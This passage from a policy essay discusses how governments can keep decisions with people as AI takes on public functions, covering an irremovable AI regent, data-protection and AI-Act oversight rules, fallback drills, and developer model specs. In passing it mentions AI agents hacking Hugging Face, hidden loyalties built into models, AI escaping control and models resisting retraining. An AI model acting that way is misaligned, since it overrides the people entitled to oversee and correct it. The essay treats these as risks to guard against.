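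Arguing that a handover is necessary also makes it harder to claim that voters consented to it. Voters who are told that any other choice means disaster are not choosing very freely. They have a further grievance if the people telling them this run the companies that created the danger, because those companies could have stopped while other options were open.

### An AI regent that nobody can remove

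Suppose all these doubts about fact turn out to be wrong in a country of 40 million voters. After years of open debate, 70 per cent of voters turn out for a fair referendum, and 60 per cent of those vote to make an AI their regent, with the final say over laws, taxes and courts. It then governs better than any parliament ever has. Hospitals are good, the innocent go free, and newspapers criticise the regent freely, but the constitution contains no way to remove it.

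Every resident gets excellent service, so the regent does well on Raz's main test. Estlund would say that the regent still needs a justification that reasonable dissenters could accept, and the referendum is the obvious candidate. The 60 per cent who voted in favour were 16.8 million people, or 42 per cent of the electorate. Elected governments often have less support than that, but they must face another election within a few years. If 600,000 young people reach voting age each year and about as many older voters die, then after 34 years more than half the electorate will have had no say in choosing the regent.

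Nobody alive today voted for the United States Constitution either, but Americans can amend it and have done so 27 times, so in some sense each generation chooses to keep it. The regent's subjects have no such choice because they have no power to change or end the regent's rule.

Defenders of the regent can point to independent central banks. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for such bodies in *Unelected Power* (2018). Among other things, the legislature should be able to state a clear goal, people's views about that goal should be fairly stable, and the body should not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses. Keeping inflation near 2 per cent roughly meets these conditions, although higher interest rates hurt borrowers and help savers. Running a whole country does not meet the last condition, because most of the job is making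 such choices.

Constitutional courts are a closer comparison, because they can strike down what a majority wants. Germany's is among the most powerful. The German constitution also contains principles that no amendment may touch, including human dignity and democracy, so democrats do sometimes make principles permanent. But Germany's permanent principles protect the people's right to govern, which the regent's permanence takes away.

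Courts also have to wait for someone to bring a case, and they rely on others to carry out their rulings. German constitutional judges serve a single twelve-year term, and each house of the legislature elects half of them. A court's final ruling can still take a long time to undo. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and Americans did not overturn the ruling by constitutional amendment until 1913. A regent that people could remove only after 18 years would still be much easier to defend than one they could never remove.

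If people could remove the AI regent, a good one would be at little risk, because voters who were happy with it would presumably keep it. The best argument against letting them remove it is that they might make a terrible mistake. A clever demagogue could talk them into dismissing a good regent, as Odysseus would have steered for the Sirens if his crew had not tied him to the mast.

A rough calculation suggests this answer is stronger than opponents might expect. Suppose a good regent is worth 10 points a year more than a parliament and a bad one 10 points a year less. If people can dismiss the regent, there is a one in five chance that they will wrongly dismiss a good one and take ten years to bring it back, an expected loss of 20 points. If they can't, a bad regent will stay for fifty years instead of five, an extra loss of 450 points. On these figures, the power to dismiss is worth having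 only if the chance of a bad regent is above about 4 per cent. The experts who looked inside their model had got that chance down to 2.3 per cent, so an irremovable regent could be the better choice on results alone.

The calculation is fragile, though, because it assumes that a regent that starts out good will stay good for half a century. If the regent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong each year, the two options come out about level. The calculation also gives no value to self-government, so someone who thinks people are entitled to make their own mistakes has no reason to accept the result, whichever option it favours.

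Liechtenstein's prince is something close to a removable regent. In 2003 voters approved a constitution that confirmed and extended his powers, which include a veto over laws and the right to dismiss the government. About 64 per cent voted for it. In 2012, 76 per cent rejected a citizens' proposal to remove his veto over referendum results. But the same constitution allows 1,500 citizens to start a process that can end in a vote to abolish the monarchy, and the prince cannot veto the outcome. He inherited his position, and the arrangement is not an ideal design, but Liechtensteiners are choosing to leave him in charge, a choice the regent's subjects could never make.

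## Rules and institutions that keep decisions with people

Liechtensteiners can remove their prince because their constitution gives them a procedure for it and because other people could run the country the next day. People who let AI do part of their governing would likewise need a procedure for taking the work back and people ready to do it. So far, most law on AI is narrower and protects individuals from decisions that a computer makes about them.

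### Automated decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. It binds companies and most public bodies. A bank may still automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary or the customer explicitly consents, but the customer can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. A legislature can also authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

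Article 22 seemed avoidable because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a housing agency whose reviewer has 72 seconds for each case might be breaking Article 22, although a tenant would have to show how heavily the reviewer relied on the system.

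Article 22 covers only decisions about particular people. If an AI system wrote a city's congestion by-law, a home carer who wanted an exemption could not use the article to challenge the by-law, because it would not be a decision about anyone in particular.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most kinds of significant decision without meaningful human involvement, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them challenge it before a person. British law has moved on the scale of delegation from roughly "AI recommends" to "AI decides subject to appeal".

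### The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, border control, courts and benefits offices. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, reverse their output and stop them safely. Other provisions require the organisations using the systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

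When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can exempt the police and border guards, the officials most likely to arrest the wrong person.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses in government, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation in the member states. Systems that public authorities already use on 2 December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. An agency that installs a benefits system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the oversight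 duty applies.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that inspectors will also find the duty hard to check. The Act requires suppliers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. A supplier can prove that it put a warning on the screen, but this doesn't show that anyone catches more errors.

The Act lists AI that helps judges interpret the law as high-risk, but not AI that drafts statutes or recommends interest rates, and it does not cover military systems. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closer to protecting the political process. States that ratify it must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must protect people's ability to form opinions freely and take part in public debate. But these duties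 are very general. States may choose how to apply them to private companies, national security is exempt, and the convention creates no court to hear complaints.

### American and British rules for officials

In the United States, the White House budget office issued the main federal rules in an April 2025 memorandum. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and offer human review of decisions where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum does not bind state governments or cover national security systems. It gives nobody a right to sue, and the White House can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. It may well not cover AI drafts of transport regulations, because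 officials still adopt the final text.

The British government's 2025 *AI Playbook* tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. It is guidance, so ignoring it carries no legal penalty in itself.

A legislature could hand its own work to AI and still comply with nearly all of these rules. Keeping that work with people would require rules about institutions as well as individual decisions, and there are at least seven plausible designs.

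### Decisions that only people may make

The simplest design is a list of decisions that only people may make. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed similar red lines for autonomous agents in critical infrastructure, including the power supply. A list for civil government might include passing a law, setting a tax, sending someone to prison and changing an AI system's goal. The last is probably the most important, because a system that can change its own goal could eventually take over the other decisions.

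People will make some of these decisions less well than AI would, and somebody will suffer as a result. A long list of decisions reserved for people would also leave them too little time for each one. Most of the regulations that British ministers lay before Parliament take effect unless one of its houses objects, and the House of Commons has the power to block them but last did so in 1979. A parliament would have more control if it chose for itself twenty AI-drafted rules to debate each year than if it approved two thousand without debate.

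### Mandates that expire

A legislature could also give an AI system its powers for three years at a time. An old precedent is the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which forbade a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament still has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years to keep the system of military discipline in force. An expiry date helps against gradual loss of control because the AI system's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to find the time and the majority to end it.

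But renewal can become routine. A national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it, yet the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Expiry dates do sometimes work, as in March 2020, when Congress did not renew the part of the Patriot Act that the government had once used to collect telephone records.

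Congress could do that because investigators had other powers. No parliament will let an AI mandate expire if that would stop pension payments, so the supplier can charge almost anything for the next three years. Even without that threat, short mandates cost more, because a supplier that may lose the contract in three years has to recover its investment sooner.

### Running the service without AI

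In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored power within about six hours, although their control software was still unusable.

A pensions agency could keep a similar ability without employing enough people to replace the AI. If the system stopped, the agency could pay everyone what they had received the month before and correct the amounts later. New claims would be harder to handle. If there were 8,000 a month and each took an official two hours, deciding them all would take about 120 officials. The agency could instead keep six officials who decide 400 claims a month from start to finish without AI. In a shutdown, they could handle the most urgent cases and train other staff. The rest of the time, the agency would have to pay their salaries and accept any extra mistakes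 they made in those 400 cases.

The agency would also have to practise. It could easily rig a drill by announcing the date months ahead, choosing a quiet weekend and having the supplier's engineers in the room. An unannounced drill that lasts a whole payment cycle is a much better test, but it will delay some pensioners' money. The legislature should decide beforehand how many late payments it will accept, and the agency should publish how many there were.

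### Separate systems and suppliers

If the same model drafts a benefits rule, applies it and reviews the appeals, it may misread the rule the same way each time. If someone had built a hidden loyalty into the model, it would also affect the legislature, the agency and the courts at once. A government could reduce both risks by buying a separate system for each task from a different company and putting each system under a different institution.

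Ball points out that America's founders set centres of power against one another rather than trying to spread power as widely as possible. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want to extend such checks and balances to AI. They treat some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because of the power these systems exercise in practice. They don't suggest that such a system is a person, and "actor" is a reasonable description of one that decides thousands of claims a day. However, an agency could misuse the idea by blaming a system that has nothing to lose.

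AI systems bought from different companies are less independent than they seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Suppose an agency's system wrongly refuses 100 claims. A fully independent reviewing system that misses one error in ten would let 10 of these refusals stand. If the reviewing system were bound to miss half of the errors because it shared the first system's weaknesses, and missed a tenth of the rest, it would let about 55 stand.

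The systems may also not be separate in practice, since two suppliers could rent the same underlying model. Running three systems costs more and produces conflicting readings of the law, but the conflicts can be useful if the government sends them to people. If two systems disagree on 2 per cent of 50,000 decisions a year, a small team could properly examine the 1,000 disputed cases.

### Public logs and appeals

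Ball also wants institutions that can trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or to an organisation under human control, while leaving people free to use AI anonymously in many settings. Governments need less privacy than citizens do, so a public log could list each official system's goal, its thresholds, and who approved each change to them, while keeping individual records private. Residents whose congestion zone had gradually expanded could then find out when it changed and whom to complain to.

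Britain's experience suggests such a log needs a penalty for noncompliance. The government made its register of official algorithms mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In November, *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since then. Departments began to publish entries the following month.

A log helps an individual only if they can appeal to somebody with time to consider new evidence and the power to reverse the decision. If the appeals officer can only rerun the same system, the appeal is a formality. A good appeal is slow, and if the agency must wait for the outcome before stopping a payment, some dishonest claimants will keep money they should not have.

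Most people with a good case may never appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims, 4,000 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins. The other 3,600 mistakes stand. An auditor who reassessed 1,000 randomly chosen refusals from scratch would find about 40 mistakes, enough to estimate the total. The law could also require the agency to recheck every similar case when an appeal reveals a fault in its rule or data, which Australian officials failed to do under the Robodebt scheme.

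### Citizens' assemblies that set goals

When AI carries out policy, whoever writes its goal has a great deal of power, and may be an official nobody has heard of. A citizens' assembly could set the goal in public instead. Its members, ordinary people chosen by lot, hear and question witnesses, then vote on recommendations. For example, they could vote on whether a home-care system should aim to reduce loneliness as well as hospital admissions.

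In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that the country allow abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-person climate convention "without filter", but its members later rated his government's handling of them 3.3 out of 10 on average. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations.

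Assemblies are fairly cheap. Paying a hundred people £150 a day for twelve days would cost £180,000, and the hall and staff might double that. The more serious objection is that voters can't elect or remove the members, so an elected parliament should have to adopt or reject the goals they propose.

An assembly could also set goals too vague to affect decisions. Almost any policy is compatible with "fair and efficient care", for example. Members should have to choose between priced options, such as 2,000 more visits to lonely people or 150 fewer hospital admissions. If AI prepares those options, it may steer the result, so members should be able to question human experts and get a second list from a rival system.

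### Shares in AI income

The designs so far depend on the government having some reason to respect them. It may lose that reason once AI can replace people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A universal income would not solve this, because the government could cut the payments.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shareholders have somewhat better protection, because a government usually has to pass a new tax or expropriate their shares to take away the income.

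In the hypothetical economy where AI raises output to 600, wages stay at 60 and owners receive 540. Suppose each AI company had to issue new shares to people who live on wages every year, equal to 2 per cent of the enlarged total. After twenty years, these workers would own about a third of the companies. They would receive 180 from the shares and 60 in wages, together 40 per cent of all income. Existing owners would lose what the workers gained, and some might invest less or move abroad.

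The shares would also have to stay with the people who received them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for very little, and a few investors gained control of much of industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people in debt would resent it.

Ownership gives people bargaining power only if their shares carry votes. In Britain, shareholders with more than a quarter of the votes can block changes to a company's constitution. If a state fund holds the shares and votes as the minister wishes, people have an income but no more influence than before. Even voting shares that people hold themselves are secure only if the government respects property rights, and a government with automated police might not. This seems a strong reason to distribute shares early, while workers can still exert pressure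 by striking.

### Rules that developers write

AI companies also try to build limits into the models themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Its red lines include the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour. OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes. In October 2026, the company revised the document and made human agency one of the document's five central values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

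*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the spec's red lines did not change, but a new section requires models to support correction and shutdown and to report any sign that somebody has compromised oversight. Models must not get around a prohibition by passing the forbidden task to another agent. If a user is about to make a mistake, the model should warn them and then let them make it. The spec also warns against models privately deciding "what future society should choose".

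Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may refuse a task openly, as a conscientious objector would, but may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. It must never help any person or group, including Anthropic, to seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation such seizures have needed in the past. It also calls for extreme caution about giving AI irrevocable, high-stakes power, and says Anthropic wants to avoid doing so for now where possible.

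An AI model that accepts correction might not be able to keep refusing to serve a tyrant, because a ruler who took over the company that makes it could retrain it to obey him. A model that resisted retraining would be harder for a ruler to misuse, but its developers could not correct it if its values were wrong. Both companies have mostly chosen to keep their models correctable. This seems right while nobody can verify a model's values, but it means other institutions have to protect the companies' controls over their models.

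These documents also do little about the lawful, gradual handover of decisions to AI. A council that automates one more department each year is not seizing power, and a model that helps it is following legitimate instructions.

Critics object that private companies are writing rules that work almost like a constitution for systems more than a billion people use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. In October, for example, OpenAI changed the instruction that models should control the side effects of their actions so that users can override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but outsiders had no vote on it.

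In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says its models should follow instructions within limits and should not pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that training them to obey only instructions that were good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to keep the limits few, but the company still chooses them.

It might be worse for a government to write these rules than a company, since a ruler could delete the clause about seizing power. Publishing the rules helps, because it let Mowshowitz compare the two versions and criticise the differences. A legislature could leave the drafting to companies but require them to publish every rule, give notice of changes and let outsiders test whether the models comply. Such tests matter because written rules do not guarantee good behaviour. For example, OpenAI already had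 a Model Spec when its agents hacked Hugging Face.

### The cost of keeping people in charge

A country that adopts all these safeguards may fall behind one that adopts none. Altman and Brockman acknowledge this pressure in OpenAI's statement of 30 November, which describes the most capable systems as increasingly vital to countries' security.

How serious this is depends on how much the safeguards slow growth. If they cut growth from 4 to 3 per cent a year, a rival without them that started level would have an economy about 21 per cent larger after twenty years. Many countries live safely beside neighbours with a bigger lead than that. But if they cut growth from 10 to 5 per cent, the rival's economy would be two and a half times as large, and it could probably afford a far stronger army.

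The cost should be nearer the lower figure if people keep a few important decisions and let AI do most of the work in between. Navies already do something like this. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot, because a person would be too slow, but an officer decides when to switch them on. This works less well if the fast decisions can start a war, since the officer may have no chance to reconsider. In that case, a country can safely show restraint only if its rivals show some too.

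### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that he calls the Manchester Compact. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants the group to agree to it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
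- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). So governments would be promising control over AI that nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

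The four guardrails also barely cover who governs. A country could meet all of them and still let a safe, well-tested AI system set its benefit rules with no appeal. But Burnham said elected governments must shape AI's future, and the compact could make this a fifth commitment. Each government could promise to keep the legal power and trained staff to take back any function it had given to AI, and to publish the results of its drills.

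Even the four may be hard to get. The G20 works by consensus and cannot punish members that break their word. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Both signed the declaration at Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023, but it committed them to very little. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, see two risks for global rules on AI. The rich democracies of the G7 could build one regime and China a competing one, or new bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI could turn out to have little effect.

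Checking compliance with an international agreement is a further problem. Inspectors could monitor the training of very large models, because it takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. They would find it much harder to tell whether another country's finance minister really makes the decisions she signs. An agreement is therefore more likely to limit what AI can do than how much governments leave to it.

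Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests preparing for a crisis that might make governments more willing to cooperate. Diplomats would draft treaties and agree on red lines beforehand, so that states could adopt them quickly. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, for example, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. Such preparation could work if an AI system escaped and did great damage. It would help less against gradual disempowerment, which might never produce a crisis that everybody recognised.

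Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes some sense for limits on the most powerful models, which one medium-sized country could hardly enforce. It makes much less sense for expiring mandates, appeals or drills, which Britain could introduce without a G20 agreement. Next year, for example, Parliament could require benefits offices to practise working without AI.
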